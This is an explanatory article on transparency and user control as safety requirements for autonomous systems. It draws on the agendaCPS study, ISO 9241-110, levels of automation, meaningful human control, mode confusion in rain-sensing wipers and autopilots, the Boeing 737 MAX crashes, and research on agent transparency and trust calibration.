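# Transparency and user control as safety requirements for autonomous systems

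## What do transparency and user control mean?

Autonomous systems are machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world for some period without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include cars that brake by themselves, warehouse robots, heating that responds to the state of the power grid, and sensor-equipped homes for older people. Researchers working on transparency and user control study what users must be able to know about such a machine, and do to it, to use it safely. Users are the people who operate, supervise or live with the machine.

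A woman who uses a wheelchair might live in a flat where sensors follow her movements and software infers where she means to go. The hall door opens at a speed that matches the wheelchair, and the system calls for help when the readings suggest an emergency. *Living in a networked world* (Geisberger and Broy, 2015) gives a home of this kind as an example of ambient assisted living, the use of sensors, devices and robots to help older or disabled people live independently.

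Suppose an autonomous system opens a door when its user doesn't want to go out. Transparency is the degree to which she can tell what the system is doing, why, what it will do next and what its limits are. User control is her effective ability to start, steer, correct and stop its behaviour. If she presses a button to close the door, she overrides the system's decision. Co-determination is a say over the system's goals, limits and settings, such as deciding beforehand which doors it may open and whom it may call.

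She also has a mental model, a working idea of how the flat behaves, and it can be wrong. She may believe that the door function is off when it is only waiting, a mismatch researchers call mode confusion, and park her wheelchair in the door's path. Parking there is an example of incorrect operation, which is an action, or a failure to act, that does not fit the system's actual state.

A system can provide transparency without user control, or the reverse. A screen might show a user that a door will open in five seconds but give her no way to stop it. Or she might have a working off switch but no way of knowing when she needs it.

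### Why untrained users turn this into a safety matter

Geisberger and Broy edited their study, agendaCPS, for acatech, the German National Academy of Science and Engineering. It came out in German in 2012 and in English in 2015. It covers cyber-physical systems, which are computers inside physical things that sense and act on their surroundings and exchange data with one another and with the internet. In *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2011), a shorter position paper from the same project, acatech had already asked for more work on human-machine interaction.

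The study's argument starts from how engineers had kept such machines safe until then. They assumed a controlled environment, in which only certain people, such as trained drivers or operators, would use the machine, and only under certain conditions, such as an authorised range of temperatures or speeds. Within those limits they could guarantee safety. According to Geisberger and Broy, industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic control systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles reflect the same assumption.

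Networked machines break it in several ways at once. Owners replace faulty parts with parts of their own and plug their phones into the dashboard. Different companies own different components, so nobody controls the whole. Bystanders have to deal with the machine without having chosen to. Users are also untrained. In the study's example, nobody can expect every driver to train for the latest version of a route planner. Pilots do get specialist instruction in how to respond when things go wrong.

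If makers cannot require training, they cannot rely on training and safety notices as much as they used to. Geisberger and Broy conclude that the running system must itself provide much of the safety, a change they describe as a move from safety at build time to safety at run time. The interface has to provide part of it by warning clearly of danger, guiding the user's attention, and giving person and machine the same picture of the situation so that they do not act at cross purposes. They therefore list interaction that the user can understand and control among the capabilities these systems need, to prevent incorrect operation that could endanger people or the environment. On this view, an interface that a layperson misreads is a safety defect even if the motors and sensors work well.

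They also want users to have as much flexibility as possible to intervene "in case of doubt", and to retain the right to assess the situation, decide and take control themselves. This is a goal for research and testing rather than a specification. In the same study, they call for systems that can decline to perform a function the user wants in an emergency with unpredictable consequences, provided that declining does not put the user at even greater risk. These two demands can conflict. During a fire alarm, for example, the woman in the flat may want the hall door open while the system keeps it shut because of smoke readings from the other side.

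Geisberger and Broy also make the broader claim that users' ability to control and co-determine a system's behaviour is key to its safety, quality and especially its acceptance, in power grids and logistics as much as in cars and homes. The argument about untrained users is sound within its scope, because it assumes little more than that such users exist. The broader claim is empirical, and the scenarios and expert surveys that make up much of the study's material cannot establish it.

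### The ISO principles

The study takes its criteria for good interaction from ISO 9241-110, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO first wrote the requirements for the ergonomics of office work at display screens, and designers came to use them for interactive systems in general. According to Userfocus' *ISO 9241 Part 110*, a summary of the 2006 edition, the principles go back to an earlier German standard. ISO revised them in 2020.

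| Principle as Geisberger and Broy list it | Counterpart in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|
| Suitability for the task | Suitability for the user's tasks |
| Controllability | Controllability |
| Self-descriptiveness | Self-descriptiveness |
| Conformity with user expectations | Conformity with user expectations |
| Suitability for individualisation | Now part of controllability |
| Error tolerance | Use error robustness |
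| Suitability for learning | Learnability |
| (none) | User engagement |

Controllability and self-descriptiveness matter most here. Geisberger and Broy describe controllability as the ability to control a process and intervene in it at any time, and self-descriptiveness as transparency of the interaction, ease of understanding, and feedback. A panel beside the hall door that reads "opening because you approached, press to keep closed" would provide both.

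The second edition of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020) changed the name "dialogue principles" to "interaction principles", merged individualisation into controllability, and added user engagement, which concerns presenting functions and information in an inviting and motivating way. ISO reviewed and confirmed this edition in 2025, so it is still current.

ISO now defines controllability as the user's control of the user interface and the interactions, including their speed, sequence and individualisation. This is narrower than the explanation in agendaCPS. Our resident could page through every menu at her own pace, in large type, and still have no means of stopping the door. ISO also states that the document does not cover the specifics of safety-critical systems or of artificial intelligence features. The principles usefully name what an interface should offer, but a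 designer cannot use them to determine how much power a person needs over a machine that moves.

The 2020 ISO text's definition of "use error" is useful well beyond offices. It covers any action, or lack of action, by the user that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. ISO prefers this term to "human error" because it does not imply that the user is to blame, and notes that such errors can come from a mismatch between the user and the interface.

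### Four forms of control

User control can mean any of four abilities: setting the system's goals and limits beforehand, approving a particular action before it happens, overriding a decision by replacing or cancelling it, or stopping the system altogether. A user can have one of these abilities without having the others.

In a case from agendaCPS, goal-setting is the user's only form of control. An older woman, Frau Huber, faints at home, and paramedics take her to hospital. Her system then follows instructions she has stored for emergencies: it texts her family, cancels her newspaper and hires a security firm to watch the empty house. She cannot approve, override or stop any of these actions while the system carries them out.

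A user who can only approve or refuse a system's actions cannot change when it asks. For example, a system might always ask before it phones for an ambulance, but its manufacturer has fixed the list of events that trigger the question. The resident can answer yes or no each time, but she cannot make it stop asking whenever she drops a book. If she is unconscious, the arrangement fails unless somebody has decided what the system should do when she doesn't answer.

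When users can override a system but have no say over its settings, they can close a door and the system will open it again ten minutes later, because the rule behind the decision is still in force. An off switch stops wanted actions, such as calling for help, along with unwanted ones, such as opening doors, and it doesn't put a better action in their place. Switching a system off is sometimes also dangerous, for example when a car simply stops acting on a motorway. Geisberger and Broy therefore ask for fail-operational processes, which keep a system working through a fault, as well as fail-safe ones.

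Similar distinctions have been made for autonomous weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports three control policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed in 2020. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the system to an operational box beforehand. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised autonomy", people monitor the system at all times and intervene when required. Supervised autonomy groups overriding and stopping together, which is reasonable for a weapon, but a home system should separate them because stopping everything may cut off help a resident depends on.

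### Levels of automation

Engineers have an older way of describing how people and computers divide work, a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in the 1970s. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses this scale and seeks an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a set of options, at level 3 a narrower set, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

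The 2000 model also distinguishes four functions that a system can automate, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The flat may gather and analyse its sensor data without human involvement but still give the resident a chance to veto a phone call before making it. Describing the whole home as "highly automated" or "hardly automated" would therefore tell her very little.

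From level 7 to level 9 of the scale, the person's control over the action stays the same, but she learns less and less about it. The scale therefore mixes transparency with control. It also leaves out limits that the user set earlier. An automated home at level 10 may take no input from its resident this evening and still stay within limits she set last month, in which case she has more control than the level suggests.

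Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The resident who no longer opens doors now has to monitor a machine that does. Researchers dispute how well levels of automation predict the way people do this monitoring. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that real-life observations diverge from the predictions. The levels are still useful for describing a design, but less so for predicting what will happen once someone uses it.

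### Meaningful human control

A different approach starts from responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed that humans must keep such control, but few could define it exactly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a theory of it. The theory builds on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold, roughly, that people are responsible for actions that come from their own capacity to respond to reasons. It sets two necessary conditions for such control.

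The tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. A smart home that opens the front door to anyone who approaches, because it detects movement but can't take account of the resident's wish for safety, fails this condition even if every component works as designed.

The tracing condition requires that the design always make it possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. As Calvert reads the condition, this person must be able to control the system and must be morally responsible for what it does. If the installer, the software company and the care service can each truthfully say that they could not influence the door's behaviour, nobody meets the condition.

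Neither condition requires people to operate the machine. Calvert argues that they can have meaningful human control without doing so, and he counts designers, regulators and society at large among those who may exert it from a distance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that higher levels of autonomy can and should go together with human control. This makes the theory attractive, because designers need not assume that every increase in automation reduces human control.

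A system can, however, be under meaningful human control while its user has hardly any control. Tracing requires only one responsible human somewhere in the chain, who may be an engineer three hundred kilometres away. In a driving scenario from agendaCPS, a traffic system sends a woman's self-driving car off the motorway at a different junction from the one planned, to improve the flow for everyone, and she has to drive the rest of the way herself. The system may well be tracking good reasons, and an identifiable planner may answer for it, but she has no say in the change.

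### Nominal and effective control

A user may have nominal control over a system without having effective control. Her control is nominal if a device, a rule or a contract assigns it to her, and effective if using it would change what happens, in time and in the direction she wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how a person can have the first without the second. Someone "in the loop" may be able to influence only the least important parts of a process. She may lack information or options, be unable to respond appropriately under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. Even someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is formally in the loop.

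Effective control needs information, time, skill and authority, and plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another.

Information means that users know enough about the system's state and what it is about to do to recognize when something needs correcting. For example, a resident who does not know that the flat's automated system has started calling for help will not cancel the call.

Time is often the hardest to provide. In another agendaCPS scenario, a car makes a full emergency stop because sensors in the road and in a child's clothing indicate that the child is running into its path. The cars behind also brake automatically, and the driver takes no part in the decision. An override button would not help, because the event is over before she could find it. Any control people have over such a machine must come beforehand, through the limits they set. A veto period can also be too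 short. Twenty seconds may be ample for a healthy engineer at a test bench but far too little for a person with stiff hands who is lying on the floor.

Geisberger and Broy warn that people who rely on assistance no longer learn the actions they may one day need, and so lose control in critical situations. The better the system performs in ordinary use, the less its users practice those actions, and their skills decay.

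Authority is the condition that interface designers most easily overlook, because it does not show on the screen. A call-centre worker may see that an alarm from the flat is false, have several minutes to act and know which key cancels it, but she lacks authority if her employer forbids her to press it. The resident also lacks authority if the care company has locked the settings.

The distinction matters for blame as well as safety. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Whatever legal duties makers and operators have, it may be unfair to blame a person who had only nominal control for an accident, and a court may find it hard to do so.

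## How do unclear interfaces lead to incorrect operation?

A person can have every means of controlling a machine and still misuse it because she is wrong about the state it is in. This usually happens when the machine changes state, perhaps in response to a sensor reading she cannot access, without any change she can see, hear or feel. She keeps acting on a mental model of the earlier state, so an action or a decision not to act that would have been right a minute ago is now wrong.

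The mismatch can be partial. Geisberger and Broy include mistakes about the user's options as well as about the system's status, so a user may know which mode a machine is in and still be wrong about what a button will do in that mode. They expect such confusion to cause frustration, rejection and dangerous operating errors. They say networking adds to the confusion because events a driver never perceives can influence what her car does.

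### The rain-sensing wiper

In *Die Zukunft des Autos*, the sociologist of technology Johannes Weyer (2006) compares the windscreen wiper of a 1970s car with one controlled by a rain sensor. The old wiper was a nuisance in light rain because the driver had to keep switching it on and off, but it had only two states, and the driver could always tell which one it was in. With a rain sensor, motionless wipers can mean that the system is off, or that it is on and has not detected enough moisture to start.

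Weyer also found what he calls a genuine defect in the sensor that Volkswagen used. Switching off the ignition also switched off the sensor without storing its setting, but the lever stayed in the "on" position. After a restart, the driver had to move the lever to "off" and back to "on" before the sensor would work again. Drivers were used to wipers that resumed whatever setting the lever indicated.

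Suppose a driver uses the automatic setting on the way to a shop, parks, and sets off again in dry weather.

| Event | Lever | Sensor, actual state | Sensor, in the driver's mental model | Wipers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves lever to "on" | On | Active | Active | Still |
| Rain starts | On | Active | Active | Moving |
| Rain stops | On | Active | Active | Still |
| Driver switches ignition off | On | Inactive | Inactive | Still |
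| Driver switches ignition on | On | **Inactive** | **Active** | Still |
| Rain starts again | On | **Inactive** | **Active** | Still |

The driver sees a lever at "on", still wipers and a dry road both when the rain has stopped and after the restart. The car will respond differently to the next shower in each case, but nothing the driver can see shows the difference.

With the ignition on, there are eight combinations of lever position (on or off), sensor state (active or inactive) and weather (wet or dry). Two cannot occur, because the sensor is never active when the lever is off. In two of the remaining six, the lever is on but the sensor is inactive. The driver can notice this mismatch in wet weather because the wipers don't move, but has no sign of it in dry weather or in drizzle too light to trigger the sensor.

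The driver's mistake here is to keep leaving the lever alone after he has parked, although that was correct before. Weyer imagines him finding out while overtaking a lorry on a wet road. He then has to work out at speed why nothing is happening, and the remedy is counterintuitive because he must switch off something that already isn't working. Weyer adds that in his own experience the sensor worked very well in 95 per cent of cases and caused irritation and stress in the rest. That figure is his impression, not a measurement, but drivers get little chance to learn about a fault that occurs only occasionally.

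The behaviour continued after Weyer's complaint. In its manual for the 2012 TT, Audi told drivers that turning off the ignition deactivates the sensor and that they must switch interval wiping off and on again to reactivate it. Audi repeated this advice in its tips for the 2015 Q7.

### Removing the fault

The simplest repair is to make the sensor follow the lever. If the lever is at "on" when the ignition comes on, the sensor becomes active, and the mismatched states disappear. But a sensor that resumes by itself is more likely to start the wipers suddenly in an automatic car wash, and Audi's TT manual also warns that this could damage them.

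Seat chose a compromise for the Leon. The rain sensor stays on after a restart but resumes working only once the car exceeds 16 kilometres an hour. A driver crawling out of a car park in the rain can still have the lever at "on" and wipers that do nothing. This fault is smaller and corrects itself as the car speeds up, but the driver now needs to know about a speed threshold that he cannot see.

A designer can also remove the misleading lever position. According to Volvo's *Rain sensor* instructions for the S60, the driver activates the sensor with a button while the lever is at 0. A button that springs back cannot still indicate "on" after the sensor has switched off. The driver still has to remember whether he pressed it, and his memory may mislead him. The sensor switches off when he removes the key or five minutes after he turns off the ignition, so it may still be active after a short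 stop but not after a long one.

Showing the state solves this. On the V90, according to Volvo's *Using the rain sensor*, a symbol appears in the driver display when the sensor is active, and at start-up the car restores the setting it had when the driver switched it off. The symbol distinguishes the two situations that looked alike in the table. Without some visible difference, the driver has to rely on memory. How prominent the symbol should be is a separate design question.

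### Searching for mode confusion by computer

An analyst can find a fault like this before anyone drives the car. She describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, and she describes what the user has learned about the machine in the same way. Then she runs both descriptions on the same events and looks for a point where they differ. For the wiper, three events are enough: lever to "on", ignition off, ignition on.

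Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) gives a general method for comparing a machine with the user's model of it, given the information the interface provides and the tasks the user has to perform. The user's model can be much simpler than the machine, as long as it separates the states that matter for those tasks. Degani and Heymann search for error states, in which the user thinks the machine is in one mode when it is in another. They also search for actions whose effects the user's model leaves out, and actions the model includes but the machine doesn't allow.

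In some designs, no mental model would be good enough to predict what the system will do. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) cites an autopilot, analysed by Degani and Heymann, whose operator could not accurately predict the consequences of certain actions. The wiper is a milder case, because a driver who knows the rule and remembers the restart can work out that the sensor is inactive. But a driver who takes over while the engine is running can't tell whether the previous driver has reset it.

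Rushby's own example is an aircraft altitude function, from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function meant to level the plane off there. At 4,000 feet he changed how the autopilot was controlling the climb. Three seconds later the autopilot, now close enough to its target, entered a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the rate of climb.

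Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed how fast the plane approached 5,000 feet. Now it cancelled the levelling-off, and with the capture function disarmed, nothing limited the climb. The captain noticed as the plane passed 5,000 feet and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The plane levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The function had armed, so he had misunderstood the fault even after seeing its result. The only sign of the vulnerable combination of modes was a window on the instrument panel that had changed from "ALT" to blank.

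Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its climb mode, which has four values, and whether capture is armed. For the pilot he used a single variable, "ideal capture". It becomes true when the pilot arms the function and false when he disarms it or the plane reaches the chosen altitude. The pilot's model fits the machine as long as this always holds:

*ideal capture is true exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is in levelling-off mode.*

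He then ran Murφ, a program that works through every state a model can reach. In 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer, it found a violation with the same sequence as in the simulator, where the pilot arms capture, the plane nears its target altitude, and the pilot then selects a new rate of climb.

Leveson and Palmer had found the same flaw by examining a specification by hand, and had suggested keeping capture armed until the plane reached its target altitude. When Rushby put this change into his model, Murφ found a new surprise. A pilot who selected "altitude hold" during the climb would now disarm capture without expecting to. Rushby fixed that, and the program found that pressing the capture button again during levelling-off disarmed the function, but the plane went on levelling off. He then made the autopilot ignore the button in that phase, and the two descriptions agreed in all seven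 reachable states.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, who at any moment may misremember whether capture is armed, and found numerous errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With both changes, no action by the pilot led to a surprise. This is good evidence that the light prevents surprises, but only for a pilot who always checks it.

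Rushby acknowledges the method's limits. He doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot. Nobody can inspect a pilot's mental model directly, so the analyst has to suppose a plausible one, for instance from training material. The analysis also leaves out excessive demands on attention and difficulty in recalling the right model. Rushby defends the method by saying that he is looking for bugs, not trying to prove that there are none. That is fair, but it means a designer learns much more from a surprise found this way than from finding none.

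Later researchers applied the approach to cars. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) distinguish ambiguities in a specification, which can make two systems built from it behave differently, from ambiguities in the interface, which leave the driver uninformed about the system's internal state. They found 23 transitions with ambiguities of the first kind and 52 that broke at least one of their interface rules. These counts are of flaws in a specification and don't measure how many drivers would make a mistake because of them.

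Continuous quantities such as speed are harder to model check because they can produce too many states to search. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines an incident on Tarom flight 381, in which an earlier version of Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. Model checking alone had difficulty with this system, and the researchers made more progress by adding simulation.

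### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that their aircraft had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), whereas the driver with the automatic wiper at least knows that his car has a rain sensor.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle more like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated too high an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time. MCAS stopped if the pilot countered it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

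Boeing left the function out of the pilots' manual and training. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to this at Boeing's request. Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know the cause of an unwanted stabiliser movement because they already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included switching off the electric trim.

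Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to respond quickly to an unintended MCAS activation. Federal guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond within four seconds, and Boeing rated such an activation as "major" rather than "catastrophic". The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to one in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

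The tests behind the assessment were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser movement without the sensor failure that might cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the control column shake, as if the plane were about to stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in flight would therefore have several problems to solve at once instead of the single one in the tests, with nothing to indicate that the problems shared a cause.

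On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report (2019), listed the missing guidance on MCAS and mistaken assumptions about how crews would respond among the contributing factors. It also listed the failure of an alert meant to warn crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's software had tied the alert to an optional display, so it did not work on this aircraft.

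The pilots' knowledge of older 737s could also mislead them. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic trim that was pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed this cut-out because it had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so pulling back no longer stopped the trim.

### Would training solve the problem?

One could argue that these are user errors that better instruction would prevent. The MAX case is evidence for this view. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same plane with the same fault. They did not know about MCAS either, but with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. They did not report everything that had happened, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

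The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, in which 157 people died, is harder to interpret. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS and the false sensor data. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but maintained that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures properly. Both can be right, because a procedure may work when a crew carries it out promptly and still be a poor safeguard if the designer relies on every crew doing so under that much pressure.

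Before letting the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, the FAA required both simulator training that covered MCAS and changes to MCAS itself. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column.

Training works best when the user can tell the relevant states apart and has time to respond. If two states look the same, an instructor can teach only a precaution, such as moving the wiper lever to "off" and back after every start. Audi's manuals effectively give this advice. It helps a driver who reads and remembers it, but it hardly helps someone who has hired the car for a weekend.

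Professional training also has gaps. Geisberger and Broy quote experts who believe that even pilots understand their aircraft only superficially and that hardly anyone still knows the control software in depth. Sometimes a trained person knows what to do, but the machine prevents it. Weyer describes a Lufthansa Airbus landing on a wet runway in Warsaw in September 1993. The wheel brakes failed to grip, and the pilots called for full reverse thrust, but the computer held it to 71 per cent, a limit that Airbus had set to spare the engines and that more pilot practice would not have raised. The panels that press a plane onto the runway did not deploy either, because only one of two landing-gear sensors had registered contact with the ground. Two people died.

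### Skills lost through disuse

Relying on training has another problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. The operator must handle whatever the designers could not automate, including the most difficult situations.

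Bainbridge explains why automation makes people worse at this remaining job. An experienced operator who is out of practice may handle the controls like a beginner, making corrections that are too large or too late. Knowledge that is seldom used becomes harder to recall. Someone who takes over suddenly must also build the current picture of the process that a person controlling it by hand would already have. Watching the process doesn't maintain that picture, because people cannot pay attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens.

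Early experience with automation can hide the problem. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand and relied on skills their successors would never acquire. She recommended giving operators regular periods of manual control, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

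Weyer's account of an accident on the Cologne underground illustrates the argument. On 23 August 1999 the electronic brake of a new train failed. The driver could have applied a separate mechanical brake by pressing a red emergency button, but he spent too long trying to get the electronic brake to work. The train ran into a stationary one, injuring 42 people, seven of them seriously. Weyer points out that modern trains are so reliable that drivers hardly ever meet such a failure. The driver's limited time with this train may also have contributed, since it was a prototype that had been in trial service for only a few weeks.

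Bainbridge wrote about workplaces, where an employer can schedule practice and test whether people still have the skills. Nobody does this for car owners or residents of automated flats, so they keep in practice only if ordinary use still gives them something to do.

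## What should an interface tell the user?

Volvo's rain-sensor symbol shows a driver that the sensor is on, but not why the wipers aren't moving or whether they will start if the drizzle gets heavier. This hardly matters for wipers, but other machines plan routes and choose between tasks, and they sometimes choose badly. A user who knows only that such a machine is on can't judge whether to intervene.

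### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what an interface should show about an autonomous system into three levels. They wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory and had robots and drones in mind. They borrow from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and anticipates what comes next. They apply this to the user's understanding of the machine.

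Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 covers the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain these projections are.

One of their examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot designed to accompany foot soldiers on reconnaissance. At level 1, its display lists the tasks it has derived from its instructions and its progress on them, so a soldier can spot a misunderstood order early. At level 2, the display shows icons on a map of the possible routes. A hazard icon might mark rough ground where the robot could overheat, a green eye marks a clear line of sight, and a blue icon with a mast means the robot lacks information about signal strength. A soldier who sees the robot take a longer route can then tell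 whether it is making a sensible detour or malfunctioning. At level 3, the display shows how fast the robot is using its resources and what that implies for the rest of the mission, which might be that the battery will probably run out before the last observation point.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as different kinds of information, and a user may not need all of them. Someone with seconds to decide may do well enough with just the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning. According to *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), Chen later extended the model so that the machine also receives information about the person's goals, reasoning and expectations.

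Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. Chen and colleagues note that a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change given as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. They recommend ranges and graphics over bare numbers, though they admit that the literature is far from clear. They cite an air traffic control experiment by Bass and others in which symbols and colours showing the uncertainty in aircraft speed and heading worked better than a probability estimate, even when the estimate came with the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path to the display did not significantly improve accuracy.

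### Trust that matches capability

More information should not always make a user more willing to rely on a machine. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities, while trust that exceeds them is overtrust and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

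Relying on automation too much or too little can cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust. They also say it should be specific to particular functions and times. The woman in the automated flat may have good reason to trust the door sensor but doubt the fall detector, or to trust the fall detector except when she is in the shower.

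It is not enough for a user's trust to match a system's average reliability. Suppose a car's route advice is right 90 times in 100. A driver who always follows it makes 10 mistakes. Another driver matches her trust to the system's reliability by following the advice 90 per cent of the time, but she can't tell good advice from bad. On average she rejects nine good suggestions and accepts nine bad ones, so she makes 18 mistakes. She can do better than the driver who always follows the advice only if something tells her *which* suggestions to doubt.

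Chen and colleagues classify such decisions roughly as follows:

| | User accepts | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| System is wrong | Misuse | Proper disuse, if the user's correction is right |

An interface that only made people more confident would increase both proper use and misuse. Chen and colleagues therefore say that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, and that a display should lower trust when it reveals that a system is unreliable. If users report more trust on a questionnaire, researchers also need to know whether the system was reliable enough to justify that trust before concluding that the interface is better.

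Calibrating users' trust is harder than defining calibration. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, suggests it as a possible benchmark for the safe design of driving automation, but notes that researchers did not yet fully understand how trust develops and changes during use.

### What happens when machines disclose more

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments that varied how much a machine disclosed to its user. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Nine of these concerned military tasks, and eight used Chen's model to design their displays. The findings depended heavily on what participants had to do.

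In six experiments, participants judged proposals from a machine, such as plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. One design compared a display of the basic plan with one that added the reasoning and one that also added projections and uncertainty. Three experiments found that people with more transparent displays were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, and one found no difference. None of the six found a change in workload. Responses with more transparent displays were faster in two experiments, slower in one and no different in another.

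Five other studies had people supervise a machine and step in when necessary. In the most realistic, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. In two of them, displays showed automatic activity next to the plant components involved, and further displays and messages described what the automation was doing. Operators reported a lighter workload, responded faster when something went wrong and noticed more deviations. In one of the two, they also rated their situation awareness higher when spoken feedback included which equipment had failed and why.

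The remaining experiment used an automated agent that started up the whole plant from cold, with separate displays of its past and current activities. The displays did not improve situation awareness or workload, and operators became worse at detecting deviations in the plant and verifying information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The type of automation and the placement of the information both changed, so the experiment cannot show which caused the decline.

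In the last six studies, people only watched, and the results were unclear. Only one of these studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. This gap matters because passengers in self-driving cars and residents of automated flats spend most of their time in this position.

The review found increased workload in only two studies. One recorded longer gazes at the display, and the other attributed the increase to having more text to read. This is encouraging, but samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a small experiment can easily miss a moderate increase. The reviewers also could not combine the results into one estimate because the studies reported their statistics differently. A lighter workload is not always better, either. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026), people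 perform best at moderate workloads and make more errors when they have too much or too little to do.

One study found better situation awareness on tests of what participants knew, but not in participants' ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

Twelve of the studies used students or other non-experts for tasks that professionals normally do, which the reviewers count as a weakness. This matters less for products aimed at the public, though a laboratory session provides little evidence about what it is like to live with a machine for many months.

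Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the three-level model, reported in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that operators' performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Neither the review nor a more recent survey, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), supports the claim that the improvement is consistent. The survey credits the model with gains in performance and trust in simulations, but also reports higher workload and slower decisions under some conditions.

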